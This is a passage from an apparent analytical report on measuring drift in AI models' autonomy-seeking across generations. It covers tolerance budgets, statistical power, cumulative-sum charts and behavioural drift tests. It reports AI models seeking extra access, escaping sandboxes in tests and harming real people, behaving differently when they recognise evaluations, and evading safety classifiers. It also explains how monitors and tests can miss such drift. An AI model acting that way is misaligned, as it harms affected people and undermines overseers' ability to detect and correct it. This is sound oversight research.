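| 2 | 55 | 35 | 0.60 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 0.60 | 50 |

The score stays level because consultations rise as fast as initiative. But in this example the extra consultations are all about tasks that people had assigned, so the number of tasks the agent both started and finished on its own rises from 20 to 50. The score can't show this because it uses only the two totals. The trend also depends on the weights: over the three generations, the score rises from 0.48 to 0.66 if initiative has a weight of 0.8, but falls from 0.72 to 0.54 if the weight is 0.2.

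An average over more components hides more about each one. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (Nogay, 2026) defines an autonomy index as (D + E + R + M)/4, where D is independence in decisions, E is autonomy in carrying them out, R is responsiveness in real time and M is the system's capacity to modify itself. If M rose from 0 to 0.6 and each of the others fell by 0.2, the index wouldn't change, although the system's new ability to rewrite itself would surely make it a bigger concern.

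### What each remedy gives up

A separate budget for each dimension would reveal the growth in the table, because initiative would have its own limit. It would also block some sensible trade-offs, such as letting an agent set more of its own tasks if it consults on all of them. Some dangerous combinations could still go undetected because every dimension is within its limit. More dimensions also mean more false alarms. Four charts that each give one false alarm in 370 readings would together give about one in 92.

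Another option is to weight each decision by its possible consequences. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine monitoring of a system's health averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Multiplying the two averages gives 8.8 for the monitoring and 13.9 for the chemicals, and it seems right that the chemicals rank higher. But scores from 1 to 10 are ordinal too, so multiplying them is no better justified than adding levels.

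Expected harm, the chance of a mistake times its severity, can be added up across decisions, but it doesn't measure discretion. An agent that makes 100 decisions alone with a 1% error rate can expect one mistake, and so can a better agent that makes 1,000 decisions with a 0.1% error rate. The second agent has ten times the discretion, but the increase uses none of the budget for expected harm. Many people would accept that, and the reasoning is similar to Anthropic's case for auto mode. However, it depends entirely on the error estimates, which are weakest for rare and serious mistakes. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible.

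Counting decisions on a fixed set of cases comes closest to a usable unit. For example, an agent might face 200 situations in which it can either act alone or ask first. If the reference model acts alone in 60 of them and the next three generations in 66, 71 and 79, the increases of 6, 5 and 8 add up to 19, the difference between the last model and the reference. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in this net count, as when a model starts acting alone in dangerous cases and asking in trivial ones. Counting every changed decision, as Usama and Qadir do, reveals these changes, but the sum over updates is then only an upper limit on the number of decisions that differ between the reference and the last model.

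The fixed set also misses some of the model's choices. Razeghi (2026) notes in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a model in use may ask a clarifying question, give a tentative answer or refuse, none of which is possible in a test that offers two ready-made responses. The possible error depends on how much the tested responses differ from those the model would produce itself. If the two distributions overlap by 70%, the failure rate in use can be up to 30 percentage points higher than the tested rate. Letting the model respond freely and then classifying its responses would remove much of this error, but the grader would make some mistakes. Long conversations would still be difficult to test because each answer changes the context for the next.

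Cases also go out of date, because a set written today won't cover tools that arrive three generations from now. Adding cases later means running the reference model on them too, and it may not be able to use the new tools.

Finally, a fixed set normally holds an agent's permissions constant, so a new default like auto mode would not change the count. A developer would have to record permissions in a separate register and give each dangerous combination its own entry, such as permission to both read confidential files and send messages outside the company.

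## How precisely tests can measure a model's tendency to seek autonomy

A budget can only count changes that are larger than a model's ordinary variation from one run to the next. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent identical prompts to two small models at the setting meant to remove randomness. The number of different answers was still 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other. At a more usual setting, nearly every run gave a new answer. These figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate how often a decision changes, but some decisions do change.

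In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026; the Stanford lecturer, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan) worked out how large a change must be for a test to detect it reliably. He checked a behavioural test the way a laboratory checks a scale, first by repeating measurements and then by comparing it against known weights.

### The questions and the score

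Kaplan's self-interest set has 30 questions, each in six wordings. They test whether the model would take options that expand its own resources, access, autonomy or persistence beyond what its task needs, which is close to measuring the discretion a model seeks. Another 30 questions, also in six wordings, test whether the model accepts its operator's decision to stop or modify it. A third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, which the model should refuse.

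On self-interest, a reply counts as aligned only if it clearly declines the extra access or resources, so a hedged reply counts as unaligned. Another AI model, the classifier, assigns each reply to a category. It agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. The aligned rate is the percentage of aligned replies, and drift is the difference in that rate between two versions of a model.

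The model only describes what it would do, so the questions measure its stated inclinations. It may act differently as an agent in the middle of a real task.

Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting can turn this off. Llama has no reasoning phase.

### Comparing a model with itself

Every version of a model answered every question twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. Across 40 combinations of model, training and settings, the two rates of aligned answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the number expected by chance alone.

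Most of the variability came from the models, and only 2–16% came from the classifier. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Adding more questions would therefore improve precision a lot, while a better classifier would help very little.

Adding more wordings of the same question helps less, because a model tends to answer them alike. In the noisiest comparison, this correlation tripled the variance, so 180 replies gave about as much information as 60 independent ones.

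### The minimum detectable drift

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For Kaplan's tests it equals 2.8 standard errors. A change counts as detected when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, a threshold that limits false alarms to 5%. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half the measurements would fall below the threshold. For 80% of them to exceed it, the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives the total of 2.8. Detecting a change with 95% probability requires a true drift of 3.6 standard errors.

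The table gives the range over two comparisons for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

With 30 questions, the minimum detectable drift is 3.2 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 8 points with reasoning off. Halving it takes four times as many questions, so detecting a drift of 1.6 points with reasoning on would take 120. To enforce a limit of 1 point per generation, a developer would need about 310 questions with reasoning on and about 1,900 with reasoning off, which is probably more distinct questions about one tendency than anyone would write.

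The 3-point figure also makes the Qwen test look more sensitive than it is. With reasoning on, Qwen gives unaligned answers 3.4% of the time, so a drift of 3.2 points nearly doubles that rate, to 6.6%. Llama gives unaligned answers about 37% of the time, and the test can detect a rise to 48%, an increase of less than a third. The Llama test therefore detects a smaller proportional change, although it needs a larger change in points.

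Rare behaviour requires far more data to measure. According to Kaplan, published rates of misalignment in open models are often below 1%, and distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

### Known doses of harmful training data

Kaplan created drift of a known strength by training both models further on answers to 6,000 medical questions. The share of answers that were subtly harmful rather than correct, called the dose, ranged from none to all. The questions and the amount of training were the same at every dose.

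Kaplan compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers, because extra training changes a model even if the content is harmless. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, relative to the original models. If Kaplan had compared each version with the original model instead, these drops would have looked like effects of the harmful advice.

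The test passed this check. With reasoning on, training Qwen on an entirely harmful dataset lowered its aligned rate on self-interest by 12 points, with an interval from 8 to 17. Training Llama on risky financial advice lowered its rate by 41 points, so the effect isn't specific to medicine.

In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, self-interest fell by about 18 points, while the average over all seven moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. An overall score would have missed the drop, which is another reason to give each dimension of discretion its own budget.

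### Drift that reasoning hides

The most important result for monitoring comes from testing the same trained versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off. The first two rows of the table below show the drift in self-interest, in points. The last row shows a reading of the model's internal state, as a percentage of its shift at the full dose.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
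|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading for power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At a dose of 75%, the answers with reasoning on showed no detectable change, and Kaplan could bound any drift at about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often. If these doses had been successive model generations, a monitor that tested only with reasoning on would have counted about 1 point against the budget over three generations, then recorded a jump at the fourth.

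Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because a model that is already 97% aligned has less room to show a change. With reasoning off, the odds of an aligned answer fell from 7.2 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1, a factor of 5.3. Dividing the reasoning model's odds of 28 to 1 by the same factor would lower its aligned rate by about 12 points. The measured drop was 1.2 points, so the ceiling effect alone can't explain why it was so small.

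Kaplan offers two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Or reasoning may restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut the drift from 21 points to 5, even though the model usually hadn't finished reasoning by then. Filling the space with repeated dots or a repeated sentence instead cut it from 23 points to 15, though that estimate is less certain.

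The model doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions. At the 75% dose, only six of 349 replies gave an aligned answer after unaligned reasoning. But the drift appears when the reasoning is shortened or switched off, which people who run these models often do to save time and money.

### What the internal readings add

Kaplan took the internal readings with published code that finds a direction in the model's internal activity separating replies that show a trait from replies that don't. The code then measures how far training has moved the model along that direction. At the 75% dose, the power-seeking reading had made 71% of its full shift, the same proportion as the answers with reasoning off. Someone with access to the model's internals would have had a warning that the ordinary test didn't give.

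A large shift in the readings shows that training changed the model, but not that it made the model worse. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did afterwards, and the model's answers became no less aligned. To show harm, a developer also has to train a matching version on harmless data and compare the two. The readings are also noisy, because two training runs on the same data with different random starting points differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits.

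Comparing model generations is harder still. Kaplan's readings compare versions of one model and scale each result to that model's own full shift. A model trained from scratch organises its internal activity differently, so a developer would have to find the direction again and have no common unit for comparing the two models' readings.

### How far the results carry

Kaplan's two models are small (8 and 9 billion parameters), and most doses had only one training run. The drift was also deliberate, and nobody has yet used the method on a provider's ordinary updates, where changes may be smaller and spread over more tendencies. Kaplan cites an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on harmful medical advice gave unaligned answers even with reasoning on. That agrees with the result at the 100% dose, but the experiment didn't include intermediate doses, so it can't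 show whether reasoning hides as much drift in larger models.

Running the unmodified Qwen on different servers changed its score by up to about 3 points, which is as large as the smallest drift the test can detect. A score from last year's report is therefore a poor baseline. It is better to rerun the stored reference model alongside the new one, on the same server and with the same questions and judge.

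A developer can do this for as long as it keeps the old weights, but an outside auditor may not be able to. *Auditing a Moving Target* audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the auditor's route of access. The fourth was still available under the same name, but a bias it had shown had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size, so an auditor who reran it as a fixed reference would have been using a reference that had changed. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice, which leaves an auditor little time to run a final comparison before a model disappears.

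### When the judge changes

The judges that score these tests are usually AI models, and developers replace them as they replace other models. Suppose a model gives unaligned replies 10% of the time. The measured rate is 7% with a judge that catches 70% of those replies, and 9.5% with one that catches 95%. If a tester switches from the first judge to the second between generations, the measured rate rises by 2.5 percentage points even if the new model behaves the same as the old one.

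Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't need to be more capable than the model it scores, because its errors cancel if it scores both versions in the same way. This is nearly right. Let p be the true aligned rate, a the share of aligned replies that the judge wrongly marks as unaligned, and b the share of unaligned replies that it wrongly marks as aligned. Then

measured rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p

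In a comparison of two models, b cancels, but the factor (1 − a − b) remains:

measured drift = (1 − a − b) × true drift

The judge's errors therefore make real drift look smaller, but they can't make drift appear where there is none. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice caught 77% of answers known to be harmful and passed all the correct ones, so a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers would show up as 7.7.

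The argument also depends on the judge making errors at the same rate on both models. If the new model's unaligned replies are more persuasive, the judge may catch only half of them instead of 70%. The measured rate would then be 7% for both models, even if the true rate rose from 10% to 14%. Checking the judge against human labels for each generation, as Lonkar's method does, could reveal the change in its error rate.

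A change of judge is the easiest of these problems to fix. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a new judge can score the old model's replies along with the new ones. This works even if the old model no longer exists, but only for questions the old model was asked.

### Questions that become too easy or too familiar

If a model already gives the aligned answer to nearly every question, the test can't show improvement and makes small declines look smaller. A finer scale doesn't help. When Kaplan had a second judge rate the replies from 1 to 7, 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct advice scored 7. At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the average changed by 0.02. Developers have the same problem with larger models. Anthropic classed a result on influence campaigns for Claude Mythos 5.1 as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated.

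The remedy is to write questions on which current models score nearer the middle, but scores on the new set can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If the reference model still runs, the tester can give it the new questions and compare it directly with the current model. If it doesn't, the tester has to give both sets to one generation, measure earlier changes on the old questions and later changes on the new ones, and add the two. Each link adds its own error, as Lonkar's bridge tests do. If each link has a standard error of 2 points, the minimum detectable drift is 5.6 points over one link and 11 points over four. The tester also has to run both sets on the same generation before the old set saturates, because a change near the ceiling moves the score by fewer points than the same change further down.

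Questions can also leak into training data, which raises a new model's score without changing its conduct elsewhere. To check, a tester can write fresh questions to the same specification and keep them private. Suppose a new model beats the reference by 8 points on the old questions and by 2 on the fresh ones. The 6-point gap may come from the leak, but it combines the noise in both comparisons. With 30 questions in each set and as much noise as Qwen shows with reasoning off, a tester could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 to 11 points.

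A test can mislead even if the model hasn't seen its exact questions. Kaplan cites an experiment in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but the model stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. New questions in the same chat format would not have revealed the misalignment.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behavioural scores can be misleading, however good the judge. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs of an alignment test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute warns in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.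 In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a narrower measure from Anthropic, in which internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 11-point rise from Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2 is large compared with a minimum detectable drift of 3 points. In the worst case, if awareness turned an unaligned choice into an aligned one in every additional transcript, the audit would record an 11-point improvement while behaviour in real use stayed the same.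 The true effect may be far smaller, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of its size or even its direction.

It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In a hacking test that AISI ran with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Believing it was in a test seems to have made it behave worse in this case.

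Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. If a tester instead discarded every bad run in which the model mentioned a simulation, a series of tests would lose more bad runs as models became more suspicious, and the record would appear to improve even if the models' behaviour did not.

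Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If two organisations that studied the same incident can't agree on why models improved, a drop in measured autonomy-seeking shouldn't give a developer more room in its budget.

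Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Kaplan's questions averaged 6 out of 7 on a scale of how likely they were to come from a test, and answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. But Kaplan didn't study models that hide drift on purpose, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

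### Testing in several settings

No single test setting reveals everything, so a tester can vary the settings and check whether the results disagree. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known but unused measurement would catch. Qwen at the 75% dose is of the second kind, because switching off the reasoning exposes the drift and takes little effort. Deliberate concealment might not show up in any behavioural test, and then the main alternative would be to take readings from inside the model.

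Each additional setting, like each additional chart, adds a chance of a false alarm. Requiring stronger evidence from each comparison offsets this but increases the smallest drift the tests can detect.

A model has the least reason to suspect a test during real use. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The rate was similar for Mythos 5. Telling a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02% would take about 235,000 independent completions from each model, by the arithmetic behind Kaplan's figure of 4,000 replies. A large developer can collect that many, but the real number is higher because completions from the same session aren't independent. The comparison also requires the same monitor for both models and,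 as with other measures from real use, a similar mix of work.

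## Detecting a trend over a few model generations

A factory can feed thousands of readings into a cumulative-sum chart, but a line of AI models produces only a few releases a year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Mythos 5 on 9 June, and by 10 November the company had also released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. At one release every two and a half months, collecting ten readings takes about two years.

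### One point per generation

Suppose the share of autonomy-seeking answers rises by 1 percentage point with each generation. Each comparison has a standard error of 1.14 points, the value used to calculate Kaplan's minimum detectable drift of 3.2 points. The threshold for reporting a change is again 1.96 standard errors, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

If the tester compares each generation with the last, the true difference is always 1/1.14, or 0.88 standard errors. The test detects the change only if noise adds at least another 1.08 standard errors, which happens about 14% of the time. Statisticians call this chance of detecting a real change the power of the test.

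A direct comparison with the stored first model does no better after one generation. But the true difference grows by a point with each generation, while the standard error stays at 1.14 points. After three generations, the difference is 2.63 standard errors and the power is about 75%. After four, the difference is 3.51 standard errors and the power is 94%.

A tester who no longer has the first model might instead add up the measured differences between neighbouring generations. Four of these differences also total 4 points on average, but the test's power is only 42%.

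| Generations since the first model | Latest against previous | Sum of independent comparisons | Latest against first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% | 42% |
| 3 | 14% | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 14% | 42% | 94% |
| 10 | 14% | 79% | over 99% |

The sum is less precise because each independent comparison tests both of its models afresh. The second model is tested once against the first and again against the third, and the errors in the two tests are unrelated, so they don't cancel. The variances of the four comparisons add, so the standard error of the total is 1.14 × √4, or 2.28 points. A direct comparison tests only two models, however many generations lie between them, so it contains only two models' errors.

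After n generations, the true difference is 0.88n standard errors for the direct comparison and 0.88√n for the sum. The sum therefore takes sixteen generations to reach the same number of standard errors that the direct comparison reaches in four. An outside auditor can use only the sum if the provider retires each model soon after its successor arrives.

These figures slightly overstate the power of the direct comparison because they hold the standard error constant. The standard error of a share of answers grows as the share moves away from zero. If the rate starts at 3.4%, as it did for Qwen with reasoning on, and reaches 7.4%, the standard error rises to about 1.4 points and the power after four generations is closer to 81%.

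Testing after every release also makes a false alarm more likely. If four later models are all the same as the first, and the tester compares each with a single set of results from that first model, at least one comparison gives a false alarm about 16% of the time. Dividing the 5% equally among the four tests keeps the overall rate below 5%, but reduces the power at the fourth generation from 94% to 84%.

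### Differences taken from one series of scores

If the tester instead scores every model once and subtracts neighbouring scores, the differences add up to the last score minus the first. Suppose five models in a row give autonomy-seeking answers 3.4%, 5.0%, 4.1%, 6.9% and 7.6% of the time. The differences are 1.6, −0.9, 2.8 and 0.7 points, and their sum is 4.2 points, the same as 7.6 − 3.4.

When the tester adds up the differences between successive generations, the middle scores cancel, as they did in Lonkar's chain of reference models. Only the first and last scores and their errors remain. The total is therefore a direct comparison of those two scores, with the same standard error and 94% power, and the tester gains nothing by taking the differences first.

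The tester can also use the middle scores by fitting a straight line through all five, which here gives a slope of 1.03 points per generation. With a steady drift of 1 point, fitting a line raises the power after four generations from 94% to about 98%, and the advantage grows in longer series. Line fitting is slightly worse than the direct comparison at detecting a sudden jump in the latest model, because it spreads the jump over all the generations.

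A tester can build such a series from stored replies alone once the older models are no longer available, provided they asked every model the same questions in the same way.

### A cumulative-sum chart of the changes

If only independent comparisons of neighbouring generations are available, a cumulative-sum chart can combine them without anyone choosing in advance how many to add. Each change is 0.88 standard errors on average, so the usual rule of setting the allowance to half the shift gives k = 0.44. Siegmund's approximation gives the following run lengths for a chart that detects only increases.

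| | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average generations to detect the drift | 4.8 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Average drift by then, in points | 4.8 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Average generations between false alarms | 32 | 88 | 227 |
| The same in years, at 2.5 months per generation | 7 | 18 | 47 |

With a threshold of h = 4, a common factory setting, the drift continues for almost two years before the chart detects it. Lowering the threshold to 2 cuts the wait to about a year. A chart that also monitors for decreases would give twice as many false alarms, or one every 16 generations with h = 2.

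The tester sets the allowance from a guess at the drift, and the guess may be wrong. If the true drift is only half a point per generation, it equals the allowance and the running total has no tendency to rise. The average wait for an alarm is then about 10 generations with h = 2 and 27 with h = 4. A direct comparison with the first model also takes longer to detect this slower drift, but it has 75% power after six generations.

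If the developer has kept its first model, charting levels works better here than charting changes, as it did for a steady trend in a factory. Suppose the tester reruns the first model alongside each new one and charts the difference between them. With k = 0.44 and no noise, the running total is 0.4, 1.8 and 3.9 after the first three generations and 7.0 after the fourth. It passes a threshold of 2 at the third generation, when the drift is 3 points, and a threshold of 4 at the fourth, when the drift is 4 points. Charting changes would not pass these thresholds until the drift reached 5 and 9 points, respectively.

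### Which mistakes cost more

A threshold that gives a false alarm every 32 readings on average would be far too low for a factory instrument that takes 360 readings a day. It may suit a developer who takes one reading per model generation, because 32 generations take about seven years. Even so, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the first ten generations is roughly one in four.

The right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with unnoticed drift. Lowering the threshold from h = 4 to h = 2 catches each drift about 4.4 generations sooner, but adds about 0.027 false alarms per generation. If a drift begins once in every 20 generations, the lower threshold is better as long as a false alarm is less than about eight times as bad as one more generation of unnoticed drift.

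An alarm that only leads to a week of further testing probably costs much less than that. One that blocks a release for several months may well cost more, particularly if competitors keep releasing. Discretion that customers have come to depend on is hard to take back, which makes a late alarm worse.

The developer can avoid much of this trade-off by using the sensitive chart to trigger a bigger test, and stopping a release only if the bigger test confirms the drift. With 120 fresh questions instead of 30, the standard error falls to about 0.57 points. A drift of 5 points is nearly nine standard errors, so the second test would hardly ever miss it if the first model can still be run. At the 5% level, the second test would confirm only one in 20 of the chart's false alarms, or about one every 640 generations. People may stop taking the second test seriously, though, after a few alarms that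 come to nothing.

### More readings between releases

Developers can get more readings by testing a model during training. A chart of 20 checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run can show when a tendency changed, and so which data to examine. It can also alert developers to a problem before release. Kaplan reports that Nghiem and colleagues, who track internal readings during fine-tuning, detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's answers became measurably misaligned. Their monitor almost perfectly separated harmful training from harmless training, including on three kinds of data it had not been built on.

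A change seen in a checkpoint halfway through training may disappear by the end if safety training comes last, and only changes in the finished model count against a tolerance budget. Checkpoints from one run also share most of their training, so 20 of them can't show what will happen when the company trains the next model on different data.

Data from real use are better suited to measuring a single step precisely. If a behaviour occurs in 3.4% of sessions with one model and 4.4% with the next, comparing 10,000 independent sessions from each would detect the rise about 95% of the time, up from 14%, provided the mix of work stays similar.

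Suppose each generation departs from the long-run trend by about 2 points in a random direction, because of accidents of data and training. After four generations, a trend test that allows for this scatter has 26% power with the 30-question set. Testing the first and last models a million times each would remove the measurement error but raise the power to only 29%. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models, and only more models can reduce it.

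Treating reruns as new readings on a chart makes this worse. If one model scores one standard error above the target, entering its score repeatedly would set off a chart with k = 0.44 and h = 4 after about eight reruns. The alarm would correctly show that the model is above the target, but it would not be evidence of a trend. Product names can cause the same double counting. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Testing both would measure the effect of the safeguards but add only one generation to the series.

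Repeated tests are more useful for checking a deviation budget than for finding a trend. The budget limits the latest model's total deviation, whether that came from a trend or from chance. Precise measurements of the first and latest models are enough to check it, but they are a poor basis for predicting the next model's deviation.

### Self-improvement cycles in SAHOO

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) followed the open model Qwen3-8B as it repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles per task. They measured drift from the initial model rather than from the previous cycle, so that short-term swings would not hide a long-term trend. Their index weights changes in meaning at 0.38, in the overall distribution of answers at 0.29, in format at 0.21 and in vocabulary at 0.12. They stop a run if its index passes about 0.44,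 which is one of the few caps on total deviation that anyone has applied.

The index rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle, at about 0.35 for code and mathematics and 0.38 to 0.40 for truthfulness. Straight lines fitted to each task had an average slope of 0.0509, but 121 of the 189 tasks were flat or falling. If the average slope had continued for 20 cycles, the index would have gained about 1.0, more than twice the threshold. The average slope therefore can't describe a steady climb, and probably comes from a minority of tasks that rose steeply.

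The levelling off isn't very strong evidence that drift stops by itself either. The stopping rule removes the runs that go furthest, which holds the average down. The number of runs that reached the later cycles is also unclear, because Sahoo and colleagues give two rates for tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. They give the same count, 173 of 189, beside both rates, and it matches 91.5%.

The index is a distance, so it can't be negative and doesn't record direction. A model that moved back and forth could have the same index as one that moved steadily one way and stopped. Two answers from an unchanged model usually differ in wording, which alone puts the index above zero.

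The larger difference from model generations is that each cycle gives the model a prompt that lists the faults in its last answer and asks for a better one. This is closer to one writer revising a draft several times than to training a series of new models, so it is not surprising that later answers change less than early ones.

### Moral values across editions

Naser's 2026 study is closer to the right kind of data. According to Kaplan, it traces changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. He adds that neither this study nor the similar ones he reviews report the smallest change they could detect. Without that figure, a difference between two editions could be drift or ordinary variation, so the study can't establish whether values move steadily. Ordinary variation can be considerable. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answers from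 the same version differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions.

A tester who measures many model lines can average over them to detect a shared drift, which a single developer cannot do with only its own models. If 14 lines all drifted by 1 point per generation, and the tester measured each with an independent standard error of 1.14 points, the average would reveal the drift after one generation with about 91% power. This would show an industry-wide shift, such as one towards agents that ask fewer questions. It would not show which companies were responsible, and drifts in opposite directions would cancel. Shared training data and shared questions would make the errors less independent than the calculation assumes.

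*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses a survey from moral psychology to compare models with each other and with a representative human sample. The differences were larger for more capable models. Newer models are generally more capable, so this could reflect a trend over generations, but a comparison across many companies' models can't separate such a trend from differences between the companies.

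Some changes do reverse. In a later study that Kaplan cites, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider can switch that name to an updated model without announcing it, so repeated tests under one name may include a new version.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

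*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often three Anthropic models used material from outside their sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In a test with more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 did so 39% of the time, Opus 5.5 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 3.1%. If the scenarios were independent, the fall from 39% to 3.1% would be about 29 standard errors, which is much too large to be noise. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% would be only a third of a standard error.

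The three figures belong to two model lines, so the steep fall and plateau they show in order of release are not a trend within one line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 5, not to Mythos 5. The Mythos line has only two points on this test, too few to distinguish a steady decline from a single drop.

A second test, Siren, covers the missing release. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. In 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of its task allowed. The rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models. The Mythos rate therefore fell by about 13 percentage points from 5 to 5.1, and by at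 least 11 more from 5.1 to 5.2.

The three figures move consistently towards less unauthorised action. Three figures would fall in order by chance one time in six, so the size of the steps is stronger evidence of a trend than their order. Comparing any two neighbouring releases would reveal steps this large, so a cumulative-sum chart is not needed to detect them.

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic has not fully established why newer models do better, though training them to respect boundaries may have contributed. The company also warns against reading the rates as measures of risk in real use. The figures that cheema quotes also show growing awareness of tests, which could account for some of the fall in misuse between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

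The result also depends on which behaviour is counted. The newest models rarely misused what they found outside their sandboxes, but they still reached outside in 21–32% of Siren's scenarios, so a budget that counted every attempt to do so would show a total well above zero.

Other tendencies showed different trends. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, although it misused its sandbox at half the rate of Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

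The models' instructions had a larger effect than most drift would. Faisal reports that removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. At the rate of drift in the worked example, a change that large would take more than 20 generations. Anthropic gives every model the same fixed scenarios, so a change in wording can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

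The next few releases will be a harder test of the method, because the rates are now close to zero and a slow increase would be easy to miss. With 1,700 independent scenarios, a rise from 0.6% to 1.6% would be detected about 80% of the time. The actual chance is lower because the scenarios reuse 26 sandboxes, and a model that escapes a sandbox in one scenario is likely to escape it in others.

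## Who sets the total, and what may be charged to it

A developer who could measure discretion perfectly would still have to decide how much is too much. The width of the slot sets the limit for the five plates. A line of AI models has no equivalent limit, though a few things could partly serve as one.

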